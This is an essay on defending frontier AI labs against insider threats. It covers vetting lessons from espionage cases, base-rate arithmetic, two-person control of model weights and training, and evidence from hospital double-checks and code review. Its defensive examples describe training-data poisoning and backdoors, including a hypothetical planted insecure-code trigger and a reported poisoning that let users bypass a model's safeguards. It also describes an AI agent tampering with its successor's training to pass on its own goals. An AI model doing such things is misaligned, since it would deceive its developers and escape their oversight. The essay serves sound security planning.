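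The evidence that people change after hiring is stronger. Just over half of the offenders who began in 1990 or later were at least 40 when they started, compared with 24 per cent in each of the earlier groups. *Personnel Security* drew on Wood and Wiskoff's *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (1992) and another government study to conclude that few people had joined the government or a contractor intending to spy. It gives no percentage, but names two exceptions, Karl Koecher and Larry Wu-Tai Chin, who were already foreign agents when the government hired them.

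Herbig describes other infiltrators. Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes while she was a student. She became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba and passed secrets to Havana for 17 years. The Cubans told another recruit, Walter Kendall Myers, to look for a job with access to secrets, and he ended up at the State Department. Infiltrators are rare, but they can do great damage. Initial screening stops some of them. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver about $70,000 while he sought work with the US government. He lied about them when he applied to the CIA, was caught before he got the job, and went to prison.

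People have often failed to act on warning signs. At least six American spies obtained or kept a clearance while spying. James Hall, an Army warrant officer who sold documents to the Soviet Union and East Germany, passed two reinvestigations despite a lavish lifestyle and conflicting stories about where his money came from. In 1990 investigators noticed the debts of David Boone, an Army codebreaker, and withdrew his access, but nobody suspected him of espionage until 1998.

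Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin, told his supervisors that he was unhappy and asked them to take away his clearance. He would have been hard to replace, so they sent him to counselling and kept him in the job. He went on to spy for East Germany. By his own account, people twice walked in while he was photographing documents, apologised for disturbing him and left.

Colleagues sometimes report what they see. Michael Allen, a clerk for the US Navy in the Philippines, made far too many photocopies, spent freely and boasted of dealings with foreign agents. His co-workers told naval investigators, who filmed him stuffing classified documents into his clothes. The co-workers had put together several odd things they noticed over time, almost none of which would have appeared in a database of arrests and debts.

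### Aldrich Ames and Bruce Ivins

Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than twenty years when he offered secrets to the Soviet embassy in Washington in April 1985. He later said he needed money after an expensive divorce. Over the next nine years Moscow paid him more than $2 million, and the Soviet Union executed at least ten of the agents he betrayed. His salary never reached $70,000 a year, yet in 1989 he bought a house in Virginia for $540,000 in cash, and he drove a Jaguar to work. His superiors also knew he drank heavily.

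A colleague reported Ames's new wealth that year. A CIA investigator found Treasury records of large cash transactions, but other duties interrupted his work, and the agency accepted for too long the story that Ames's Colombian wife came from a rich family. Ames also passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

Automated checks might have sped up the Ames investigation, but some would have missed important evidence. A credit report, for example, would not have shown his house purchase, because he bought the house without a loan. By 1990 the CIA already had the decisive facts but lacked someone with the time and authority to follow them up.

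Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist who worked with anthrax at the US Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The FBI concluded that he alone had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people and made 17 others ill in 2001. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters had come from.

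His vetting failed whether or not he was guilty. A panel of mostly psychiatrists reviewed his medical records and reported in 2011 that his history should have barred him from a clearance. He had been obsessed with a student sorority for decades and had broken into its houses. In 2000 he told a therapist about a plan to poison a former colleague. The panel found that the Army could have learned of his disqualifying behaviour from the people who treated him. He had signed forms that let the Army consult them, but nobody followed up.

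Ames's warning signs were mostly financial and visible to his colleagues, while the worst of Ivins's were psychological and better known to his therapists than to his employer. A yearly medical and psychological review, with someone responsible for reading the earlier records, would have had a better chance of flagging Ivins than any database search. It would probably have revealed little about Ames beyond his drinking.

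### Why most flags are wrong

Even a lab that followed up every warning sign would have a base-rate problem, because so few of the people it screens are harmful insiders. In an invented example, a lab has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom will one day do it serious harm. Its screen flags 80 per cent of them and 10 per cent of everyone else, which is better than the espionage studies give any reason to expect.

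The screen flags 4 of the 5 insiders. It also flags 10 per cent of the other 4,995 people, or about 500. Only 4 of roughly 504 flags are right, which is 0.8 per cent. In general, if p is the share of insiders among the staff, s the share of insiders whom the screen flags and f the share of innocent people whom it flags, then:

share of flags that are right = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Because insiders are so rare, catching more of them hardly raises the share of flags that are correct. A screen that flagged all five would raise that share only to 1 per cent. For half of the flags to be correct, the lab would have to cut false alarms from 500 to 4.

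Repeated screening adds false alarms. If the screen ran once a year and its errors were random, 41 per cent of innocent staff would be flagged at least once within five years. In practice the errors would not be random, and the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly because they had relatives abroad or an old debt.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council study, includes a similar calculation. The study was done for the Department of Energy, which was using polygraphs to test staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. It assumes 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test somewhat more accurate than the research supported for screening. It then compares a threshold set to catch most of the spies with one set to clear most of the innocent employees.

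| Screen | People screened | Insiders or spies among them | Insiders or spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented AI lab | 5,000 | 5 | 4 | about 500 | 0.8% |
| Polygraph, sensitive setting | 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, strict setting | 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |

At the strict setting, 95 per cent of the people flagged are still not spies, and eight of the ten spies pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. Agencies value it mainly because people confess during the test. In a 1993 letter quoted in *Personnel Security*, the National Security Agency credited such admissions with over 95 per cent of what it learned about people who failed its standards. Because the test works mainly by frightening people into confessing, Ames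 could pass as long as he kept calm. US law bars most private employers from using the polygraph for screening.

The example's rate of one insider in a thousand may be far too high for espionage. Herbig counted 37 people with clearances who began spying or committing related offences between 1990 and 2015. That is fewer than two a year, from a cleared workforce of more than 3.2 million in 1993. Undetected spies would raise the rate, and ordinary theft for a new employer is surely more common than spying for a state. But if insiders are rarer than in the example, an even smaller share of flags will be correct.

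### Using an imperfect screen

A flag can still be useful when it is probably wrong. In the hypothetical lab, a flag raises the chance that someone is an insider from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 125. That is far too low to justify dismissing anyone, but it could justify an hour of checking. Many flags will have an innocent explanation that a reviewer can confirm quickly, such as an inheritance or a visit to a sick parent. If a second, independent inquiry performed as well as the first, about 3 insiders and 50 innocent people would remain flagged, so about 6 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. Real inquiries would do worse, because the second reviewer usually reads the same records as the first.

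Vetting then depends on the lab treating a flag only as a reason to investigate, which is hard once people believe they have found a traitor. In the late 1990s, the FBI was hunting for a spy who turned out to be Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents. It fixed on Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer, who was suspended from work for well over a year.

A lab can also match scrutiny to access, examining most closely the people who could do the most harm. If 200 of the 5,000 staff can export weights or change a major training run, the same screen applied only to them would flag about 20 innocent people, few enough for a careful and private inquiry into each. The share of flags that were correct would not improve unless insiders were more common in this group, but each insider found there could have done more harm. *Personnel Security* called for the government to concentrate on its most sensitive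 posts for this reason, and suggested ranking employees by the harm they could inflict. Gekker and colleagues recommend that AI companies also repeat the checks whenever someone's access to sensitive information changes significantly.

Grading has gaps. Herbig found that 62 of the 209 offenders held no clearance when they began. Of these, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access, and ten relied on their memory of secrets they had learned earlier. Former lab employees who remember algorithmic insights would resemble the second group, and vetting that ends with employment doesn't cover them. Grading also depends on compartmentalisation. If most engineers can read most of the code, as people familiar with OpenAI have described, nearly everyone belongs in the top grade for algorithmic insights.

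Supporters of screening also argue that it deters people. Some may not apply for a sensitive job, or may drop a plan, because they expect to be checked. This is plausible, and officials who use the polygraph believe it, but nobody can count the crimes that screening deters. Fear of screening can also prompt a crime. In 1984 Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer on stealth aircraft at the defence company Northrop, had fallen into debt after his marriage failed. His five-yearly reinvestigation was approaching, and he expected to lose his clearance and his job when investigators found the debts. He tried to sell secrets to the Soviet Union to raise the money, and the FBI intercepted him.

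Cavanagh's employer might have prevented his crime at little cost by offering him help with his debts. US agencies run confidential counselling services for staff with personal problems, and nearly 80,000 federal employees used them in 1994, more than four in five voluntarily, according to *Personnel Security*. The commission thought such help almost certainly prevents some espionage, but could not measure how much. It insisted on confidentiality because staff who expect the security office to hear about their troubles will stay away. James Hall reportedly went to a military programme for help with his drinking while he was spying, but did not return after a counsellor warned him that attending could damage his career.

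## Two-person integrity in model development

Screening will fail to keep some untrustworthy people away from sensitive work. Two-person integrity limits what such people can do alone. It applies to every employee who attempts a critical operation, so no one has to predict who will turn against the lab.

### The rule and its origins

The US military applies two-person control to nuclear weapons and to the secret keys that encrypt its communications. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines it as continuous surveillance and control of material by at least two authorised people, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures" and each familiar with the security requirements.

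*Two-Person Integrity*, a military training text, describes physical safeguards for encryption keys. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles the keys. The keys' container has two combination locks, and nobody may hold both combinations. Minuteman nuclear missile crews work in a similar way. Each of the two officers can open only one lock on the safe that holds the codes for checking a launch order, and the two launch switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

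Locks and distance ensure only that two people are present. The U.S. Air Force's nuclear weapons safety instruction, *AFI91-101* (2020), also sets conditions on who they may be. Each needs a commander's authorisation, a current certificate of personal reliability, the right training and an assignment to the task. Each must be able to detect a wrong act promptly and must immediately step in to stop it. Military personnel who fail to do so break military law.

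The hardest condition to meet is that the second person must understand the task well enough to notice when something is wrong. A cook with a security clearance could watch a missile technician all day without noticing a wrongly connected cable, and a lab's lawyer who approved a change to training code would be no more likely to notice a flaw in it.

Air Force staff must report a violation whenever a lone person in a protected area has had the opportunity to tamper, even if nothing happened. By that standard, a lab would violate the rule every day that one engineer, even an honest one, holds sole administrator rights over the stored weights.

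The U.S. Air Force has also lowered its stated aim for the rule. Its 2013 instruction, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs*, was meant to ensure that a lone individual could not perform a wrong act. The 2020 text is meant only to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act.

### Controls that resemble it

Separation of duties divides a process among several people so that nobody controls all of it. In an accounts department, one employee orders goods and another pays the invoice. In a lab, one team might write the filter that removes bad training data while another launches the training run. But each team still works alone on its own step, so whoever writes the filter can weaken it, and the launch team will use it without reading it. NHIMG, a trade glossary, treats two-person integrity as stricter than separation of duties because it also protects the approval path,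 which includes the software and permissions that decide whether an approval counts.

A lab can require several people to take part in decrypting its model weights by dividing the key among n holders so that any m of them can rebuild it, but fewer cannot. When m is 2, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the line, away from the axis. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. For larger m, a curve of degree m − 1 replaces the line.

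The two holders who rebuild a split key don't have to know what it will open, or why. Once they have rebuilt it on a computer, whoever controls that computer may be able to copy it. Adding holders makes it easier to find two when needed, but it also creates more pairs who could conspire. Going from five holders to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 10 to 190.

Ordinary code review resembles two-person integrity, since a colleague reads a change before it enters the shared code. But the author often chooses the reviewer, and reviewers mostly look for mistakes rather than deceit. Depending on how it is configured, the review software may let the author edit the change after approval, or let an administrator skip the review. At many labs, the most dangerous changes may also be outside the source code, in datasets, settings and launch commands. A lab can turn code review into two-person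 integrity by closing all these gaps.

Logging records what someone did so that others can investigate later. Google's logs eventually exposed Linwei Ding's copying, but they didn't prevent it. The U.S. Air Force sometimes accepts such after-the-fact evidence in place of two-person control, letting staff protect some nuclear components with seals that reveal tampering. Seals are not enough if a live code that nobody can overwrite passes through the component, or if there is no procedure for withdrawing the component's certification. This is probably because discovering tampering helps only if someone can still correct the problem.

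An AI lab could decide which actions need a second person's approval by whether they can be undone. A log is enough for a changed setting in a small experiment, because someone can change it back. Exporting model weights needs approval beforehand, because nobody can recall them once they are stolen.

### How software enforces the rule

Multi-party authorisation applies the two-person rule to computer systems. NIST's glossary entry for *dual authorization* keeps the requirement that both people be able to detect a wrong procedure. The matching control in NIST's security catalogue is looser. According to the copy in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, it calls for two authorised people to approve whichever commands an organisation selects, so a lab could satisfy the wording even if neither person checked what they were approving.

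A stricter procedure might apply when an engineer needs to copy a new model's 2 terabytes of weights to a second data centre that will run the model for customers.

1. The engineer files a request that states the file, the destination and the purpose. The system identifies the file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents. Any change to the file produces a different hash.
2. The system picks an approver from a list of people who understand how the lab stores and runs its models. It excludes the engineer's managers, subordinates and close teammates.
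3. The approver signs in on a separate device and reads the request there, so the engineer cannot show a false version. She asks the staff of the receiving data centre whether they expect this model, and confirms that the destination is theirs. She can refuse.
4. If she approves, the system gives permission to the transfer software rather than to the engineer. The permission covers one file and one destination, and expires after an hour. At 10 gigabits per second the transfer takes about 27 minutes. The file travels in encrypted form, and only the receiving machines hold the key.
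5. The system records every step in a log that accepts additions but no changes, and a separate team runs the log. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so deleting or altering an entry breaks the chain.

Commercial products already offer parts of two-person integrity. Amazon Web Services, for example, can block a protected operation unless a set number of approvers agree to it within a time limit.

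Two-person control is much weaker if the requester can choose the approver. Suppose one approver in twenty would sign anything. An insider who knows which one and can choose them succeeds every time. If the system chooses at random, the insider has a 5 per cent chance per attempt. The system must also keep the same approver when someone withdraws and refiles a request, because otherwise ten attempts would raise the chance of success to 40 per cent. The NIST control suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder, and random selection does this automatically.

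Random selection of approvers also benefits from screening, which keeps the number of harmful insiders low. In the hypothetical lab of 5,000 people with 5 harmful insiders, an approver drawn at random from the other staff has a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of being another harmful insider. The real chance could be much higher if a foreign intelligence service knew who the approvers were and recruited one of them. Careless approvers are a more common danger than disloyal ones.

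Two-person control fails if one administrator can bypass it. Whoever maintains the approval system might add a fictitious approver, reduce the required number of approvers from two to one, or install altered software. A storage administrator might read the weights directly from a disk or a backup without approval. A lab therefore has to require two people to approve changes to the approver list, the rules and the approval software. It also has to encrypt every copy of the weights, including backups, and release the key only to software that two people have approved.

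The check also has to bind executives, who can often pass off unusual access as a business need, as Banerjee and Aarne warn.

### Which operations need two people

A critical operation is one that could leak or corrupt a frontier model. Banerjee and Aarne call for multi-party authorisation for changes to datasets, updates to the filters that clean them, and deployment of a new model. The same reasoning extends to raw weights, the largest training runs, safety tests and reward code, the software that scores a model's answers during training so that the model learns to give high-scoring answers.

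| Operation | What one insider could do alone | What the approver has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or copying raw weights | Steal the model | Whether the task needs the file itself, and where the copy will go |
| Changing training data or its filters | Plant a backdoor or a secret loyalty | Where the data came from, and whether the filters still work |
| Changing reward code | Train the model towards harmful behaviour | Which answers the new code would score highly |
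| Launching one of the largest runs | Substitute other data, code or starting weights after their review, or waste weeks of computing | Whether every input matches its approved version |
| Changing safety tests | Hide a fault that the old tests would have revealed | Whether the new tests still catch models with known faults |
| Releasing a model | Put a corrupted model into service | Whether the released model is the one that testers examined |

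Two-person control of access to raw weights is practical because staff should rarely need that access if they use the copy-resistant interfaces that RAND recommends. For example, an engineer can measure a model's accuracy without approval by sending it questions through such an interface and reading the answers.

Release needs its own check even if two people approved everything before it. Banerjee and Aarne worry about a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. An approver can detect the swap by comparing the released file's hash with that of the file the lab tested. The system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before any user's message) needs the same comparison, because an insider who changed it could insert the phrase that triggers a backdoor.

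Checking weights against a fixed hash doesn't work well during training, because the weights change constantly. A lab therefore has to control what goes into the run and sign the copies it saves along the way. Banerjee and Aarne would like labs to be able to repeat a training run exactly, so an auditor could check the result independently, but they say this needs more research.

Most research involves none of these operations. In a typical small experiment, a researcher trains a small model from scratch on a copy of approved data, compares two settings and deletes the model. A malicious change would do little harm beyond ruining the experiment. If the team later wants to use the new setting in a major run, a second person reviews it then. That one review can replace hundreds of earlier ones, most of them for ideas that are never adopted. Approvers also have more time for each request when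 they receive fewer.

Small experiments do need a second person when their outputs are used to train a larger model. Banerjee and Aarne describe subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model by training on data it generated, even when the data seems unrelated to the trait, provided both come from the same base model. An insider could train a secret loyalty into a spare copy of a frontier model, have that copy write thousands of harmless-looking answers, and offer them as training data. A lab should therefore record which model wrote each piece of synthetic data and review the data before using it in a major run.

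### A change to the data mix

The data mix is the proportion of training data that comes from each source, such as websites, books and computer code. In a hypothetical example, a lab is about to train a large model for programming. An engineer proposes raising the share of code from 20 to 25 per cent by adding a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads. Nine-tenths of the dataset comes from public code collections. The rest is answers to programming questions written by one of the lab's own models.

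The engineer has secretly added 250 documents to the synthetic part of the training data. Each shows a login routine with a subtle security flaw, next to comments in a style common among US government contractors. The engineer wants the model to write secure code for most customers and insecure code for those contractors. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a similar fictional attack, in which a coding model adds exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of American software.

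Reading a sample of the data would almost certainly not reveal the attack. In the experiment where 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, those documents averaged 1,150 tokens each. If documents in the new dataset are the same length on average, it contains about 87 million of them. A reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. She would have to read more than a million to have a 95 per cent chance.

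The reviewer therefore has to check how the dataset came about, and she can begin with the reason for the change. The engineer should have trained small models with and without the new data, and the reviewer can repeat the comparison to see whether the data helps. This would not expose a backdoor, but it would make it harder to invent a pretext for adding data.

Next she rebuilds the public part of the dataset by downloading the code again from the recorded addresses, at the recorded versions, and running the lab's approved processing software on it. If the hashes match, nobody inserted anything by hand along the way. She then compares the synthetic part with the log of the generating model's output. The 250 extra documents have no entry in the log, so in this example the comparison catches the engineer, however innocent the documents look.

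A more careful insider would have instructed the generating model to write the flawed answers, and then the log would match. So the reviewer also has to read the model's instructions and check its hash to confirm that it was an approved model.

The reviewer then examines the filters. The engineer may have exempted the new source from a filter or relaxed a threshold, perhaps with a plausible comment about speed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend canary tests, in which a lab plants samples that a working filter should remove. The reviewer should choose the samples herself and keep them secret from the engineer.

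She should also read some of the documents the filters rejected. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker needs a thousand times as much poisoned data if a filter catches 99.9 per cent of it. An attacker who could not see the filter would have to submit 250,000 documents to get 250 through, and almost all of them would end up among the rejects, where they are much easier to find. An insider who has studied the filter can avoid leaving this evidence, which is a good reason to restrict who may read the filtering code.

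The reviewer's last check is how often the run will repeat each source, since repetition can give a small source more influence. She then approves the hashes of the finished dataset and its settings. The training system will not start with anything else, so the engineer cannot swap the files after she approves them.

Even this review can miss some poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne describe inductive backdoors, which a model acquires by generalising from training examples that need not contain either the trigger or the harmful behaviour. They know of no technique for detecting these backdoors or data that works through subliminal learning. Rebuilding the dataset would still reveal such examples if the insider had inserted them by hand.

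Comparing training data with its public source would not reveal poisoned samples that were already in that source. According to Banerjee and Aarne, in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code collections that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. An insider could publish poisoned code under a false name and then propose that the lab include it, and the reviewer would find that it matched the public copy exactly. Her best defence is to ask why the engineer wants those particular collections, and to insist on a general selection rule instead of a handpicked list.

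The reviewer in this example needs to know almost as much as the engineer, which conflicts with compartmentalisation. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work on data filters among teams so that no insider understands the whole system. They acknowledge that this could lower the quality of the filters and would concentrate power in the few researchers who know how the parts fit together. A lab can combine compartmentalisation with two-person control if each compartment includes several qualified people. With only two, each would be the other's only possible approver, so the system could not choose one at random.

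### Managers and emergencies

When a manager requests an export and one of her own staff approves it, the pair fails the definition, even though both are authorised and may understand the task. The employee can recognise a wrong act but may not feel able to stop it, because the manager decides the employee's pay and promotion. The U.S. Air Force bars some pairings, such as two people who both have only interim certification, but its list doesn't mention rank. Military law supports junior team members, who have a legal duty to stop a superior's wrong act. An employee at an AI lab has no such protection.

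Two-person control is also weak when a manager approves a subordinate's request, because the manager may have told the subordinate to file it. One person has then made both decisions. The simplest solution is to bar everyone in the requester's line of management from approving the request. This does not work for a chief executive's own requests, because everyone at the lab ultimately reports to the chief executive. A lab could assign those requests to an approver whom only the board can dismiss.

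Requiring two people can also delay the response to an emergency. For example, an engineer might notice at three in the morning that someone seems to be copying a model's weights, but be unable to reach the approver on duty. Under the NIST control, organisations should consider the risk of requiring two approvals when they need an immediate response. The Air Force allows one person to act alone if an emergency threatens people or the weapon, but that person must report it afterwards. Exercises do not count as emergencies.

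A lab should let one person stop work but require two to start it or release anything. An engineer can cut the network connection, suspend an account or pause a training run without permission, but restarting the run or moving the weights requires a second person, even at night. A malicious employee could abuse the power to stop work, but everyone would notice and the lab could resume. The idle time would still be expensive. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, a run on 100,000 chips loses $200,000 for every idle hour, more than enough to pay for an approver on duty in another time zone.

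Some labs may still want an emergency override that lets one person make changes. This would give an insider a reason to invent an emergency, so the override should alert several people immediately, expire within an hour or so and lead to a review the next day. It should never permit an export of weights, even during a fire or flood at the data centre. A lab can prepare for those by storing an encrypted backup elsewhere in advance, with two people's approval.

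### Code written by an AI agent

AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, now write much of the code at AI companies. Banerjee and Aarne report that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that AI had written all of his code in December 2025. Two-person control depends on the number of people involved, so a lab has to decide how to count agents.

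If an employee asks an agent to change the reward code for a major run, then reads and approves the change, it is still the work of one person. The second person is there to stop the first from doing harm, but here the employee decides both what the agent will write and whether to accept it. An employee who wants a backdoor can use the agent to make one. The agent might refuse an openly harmful request, but the employee can divide the work into innocent-looking pieces or try another agent.

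Approval software commonly checks that the author and approver of a change have different accounts. If an employee has an AI agent write a change under the agent's own account, the software lists the agent as the author and the employee as the approver, and the change passes with only one human involved. To prevent this, a lab has to link every agent session to the person who started it and bar that person from approving its work. Agents can also start other agents, so the link has to lead back through all of them to a human.

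A second agent could review the first one's work, but if the employee writes the reviewer's instructions, the employee still controls the whole process. A reviewing agent is a real obstacle if the security team runs it and the employee cannot change its instructions. It can read every line of every change without getting tired, and may notice things that a human would miss. But an insider can test versions of harmful code on a similar model until one passes. If both agents run on the same model, they may also miss the same problems.

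Banerjee and Aarne also consider the agent itself a possible attacker. A model that had developed goals of its own might tamper with the training of its successor to pass those goals on. They think current models probably lack the ability to do this but could gain it soon. Another copy of the same model is therefore a poor choice to review code the model wrote, because the copy might share its goals.

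An agent may also start work without a specific request, for example when it fixes a bug that an automatic test found. No human has yet made a decision about that change, so for a critical operation, two people have to review it, neither of whom wrote it.

Two-person integrity requires both people to understand the task, which is hardest when an AI agent writes the code. When an engineer writes code by hand, at least one person usually knows how it works. An agent can produce thousands of lines in an hour, and an employee may approve them after a quick look at the test results. If the second reviewer does the same, neither of the two people who approved the change could have recognised a wrong step. Labs could limit the size of agent-written changes to critical code and require the employee to explain each change to the reviewer in their own words.

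## How often the second person catches the first

Two-person integrity works only if malicious insiders are rare, two of them seldom act together, and the second person actually checks the work. The last condition matters most and is the most doubtful. A reviewer who glances at the test results and clicks "approve" has followed the procedure without making the lab any safer.

### Collusion and carelessness

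In an invented example, 50 people at a lab can carry out critical operations, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of turning against the lab in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9 per cent

If any of the 50 could act alone, this would be the lab's yearly risk. If every operation instead needed approval from another of the 50, and approvers never missed a harmful request, a disloyal employee would need a disloyal partner. The 50 people form 1,225 possible pairs. If people become disloyal independently of each other, the chance that both members of a given pair do so in the same year is one in a million, and the chance that this happens to at least one pair is about 0.12 per cent. The real risk would be lower, because the two would have to find each other, and either might approach a loyal colleague who reports them.

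Inattention does far more damage. If approvers wave half of all requests through unread, a lone insider succeeds half the time. The yearly risk is then about 2.4 per cent, some twenty times the risk from collusion. Leaving collusion aside, the general formula is:

remaining risk ≈ P × (1 − r × d)

P is the chance that at least one person turns against the lab, r is the share of requests that approvers read, and d is the share of harmful requests that approvers recognise when they read them. An approver who reads every request but recognises half of the harmful ones leaves the same 2.4 per cent risk.

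Cutting the number of people with access from 50 to 10 lowers the risk to about 1 per cent, even without any review by an approver.

| People with access | At least one turns | At least two turn | A lone insider gets past approvers who skip half of requests | The same, if they skip one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.0045% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

On these figures, cutting the list to 10 people helps as much as getting approvers to read nine in ten requests instead of five in ten.

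The weakest assumption is that employees become disloyal independently of one another. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee may tell that person to recruit another. But even if one insider in ten had a partner on the list, the risk from collusion would be about 0.5 per cent, a fifth of the risk from approvers who skip half of the requests. The uncleared spies in Herbig's data who relied on an accomplice's access don't count here, because only one of the partners could have approved anything. Colleagues can also help an insider without being disloyal, like the former intern who scanned Linwei Ding's badge at Google. An approver who signs as a favour should therefore be counted as careless.

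The 0.1 per cent rate is a guess, roughly 2,000 times the known rate of espionage among Americans with clearances. Carelessness is a larger risk than collusion even if that guess is wrong. At 1 per cent, the chance in a given year that at least one of the 50 turns is about 40 per cent, and the chance that at least two do is about 9 per cent. Approvers who skip half of requests leave a risk of about 20 per cent. At lower rates collusion matters even less, because its probability falls with the square of the rate.

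The same rarity explains why approvers stop checking requests. Suppose the 50 people file 10,000 requests a year and share the approvals equally, so each handles 200. If each insider files one harmful request, an approver would see one about once in a thousand years. Approvers who never read the requests will almost certainly go a whole career without seeing any harm from it, and their colleagues will appreciate the quick replies.

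### Double checks in hospitals

No AI lab is known to have published a trial of two-person control, so there is no direct measurement of how often a lab's approver would catch a harmful request. Hospitals have measured a similar check, in which a nurse must ask a second nurse to verify details such as the patient, the drug and the dose before giving certain drugs.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research up to October 2018, found 13 usable studies and rated three as good. In one of the three, observers at a Finnish hospital watched nurses give 1,058 doses, and the odds of an error were less than half as high when two nurses had checked. Another was an experiment with 43 pairs of nurses and a simulated patient, in which researchers planted a wrong drug and a wrong dose. All the nurses in the double-checking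 group noticed the wrong drug, against 54 per cent of the single-checking group. Only 33 per cent noticed the wrong dose, against 9 per cent. However, the two groups handled different drugs. The double-checking group gave insulin, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whether or not the rules require a double check.

The largest trial reviewed by Koyama and colleagues covered 129,234 doses on three geriatric wards. Errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per thousand doses with double-checking, but the researchers relied on patients' charts and voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors. The reviewers found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. They also described a British children's hospital where nurses completed most steps of the check at least 90 per cent of the time, but checked the dose calculation, the step where the second nurse most needs to think for herself,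 only 30 per cent of the time.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at how nurses check each other's work. Observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses, and a reviewer who did not know which doses had been checked compared the observations with the patients' records. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did some form of full check on more than nine in ten of these, but only 36 checks, or 1 per cent, were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse had "primed" the second by sharing information that could influence her judgement.

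Where the hospital required double-checking, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between the checks and fewer or milder errors. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average. So few of the checks were independent that the study provides almost no evidence about how well independent checks work. It does show that staff can follow a double-checking rule almost perfectly and still leave out the independence that was supposed to make it work. The equivalent in a lab would be an engineer who writes to a colleague, "Routine copy to the second data centre, can you approve?" The colleague then reads the request expecting a routine copy.

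Nurses also chose to double-check about a quarter of the doses for which the hospital didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses. Perhaps nurses asked for a check when they had doubts and so paid attention to the answer, or perhaps more careful nurses ask for more checks. Either way, a lab can't rely on voluntary checks against insiders, because someone planning a theft won't request a check.

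Simulations show in more detail how checks fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, a study of emergency treatment, reports 29 errors that a double check could have caught before the drug reached the patient, but none was caught. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong. People who are good at noticing hazards may still be poor at checking one another. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise with planted hazards, participants typically spotted or avoided six of eight hazards but performed only one of the seven items in the double check.

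The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which advises hospitals, objected that a lack of good studies is a poor reason to abandon independent double checks. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* advised hospitals to keep them but use them judiciously. That is a fair reading of the evidence, which shows much more wrong with how nurses usually check than with checking itself.

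Nurses' slips also differ from an insider's attack because a nurse who misreads a label isn't trying to hide the mistake. An insider will make a harmful request look as ordinary as possible, so approvers at a lab may catch less. But review may also deter insiders, which it can't do with honest mistakes. An insider who expects prison if caught, and thinks there is an even chance that somebody will read the request, may never file it. If half of would-be attackers gave up for that reason, the 2.4 per cent in the example would fall to 1.2 per cent, but nobody has data on how many would give up.

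### What code reviewers find

Code review is closer to what an approver at a lab would do. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified more than 700 defects that reviewers had found in industrial and student software. Three-quarters were problems such as confusing structure, which make code harder to understand and change but don't affect what the software visibly does. This suggests that reviewers often read for clarity, so they could miss an insider's malicious code if it is clearly written.

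For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better. Reviewers of a lab's training code would face a much larger system, usually without being told that anything was wrong with it.

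One possible remedy is to add reviewers. If one reviewer had a one-in-three chance of finding a given flaw, two working independently would find it 56 per cent of the time, and five would find it 87 per cent. But reviewers may not work as hard when they know others are checking the same work, which would make the gain smaller.

### When extra guards weaken security

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. An added guard may cause the failure he was hired to prevent, for example by being an insider himself, which Sagan called a common-mode error. Guards may also shirk because they assume others are watching. And managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise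 avoid, which he called overcompensation.

Adding a reviewer could let more mistakes through if each person relies on the other, as an example with invented numbers shows. An engineer working alone catches 90 per cent of her own mistakes, so 10 per cent get through. A reviewer who caught half of the rest would reduce that to 5 per cent. But the engineer might relax because someone will check her work, and catch only 75 per cent. If the reviewer trusts her and catches only 40 per cent of what remains, 15 per cent get through, which is more than when she worked alone.

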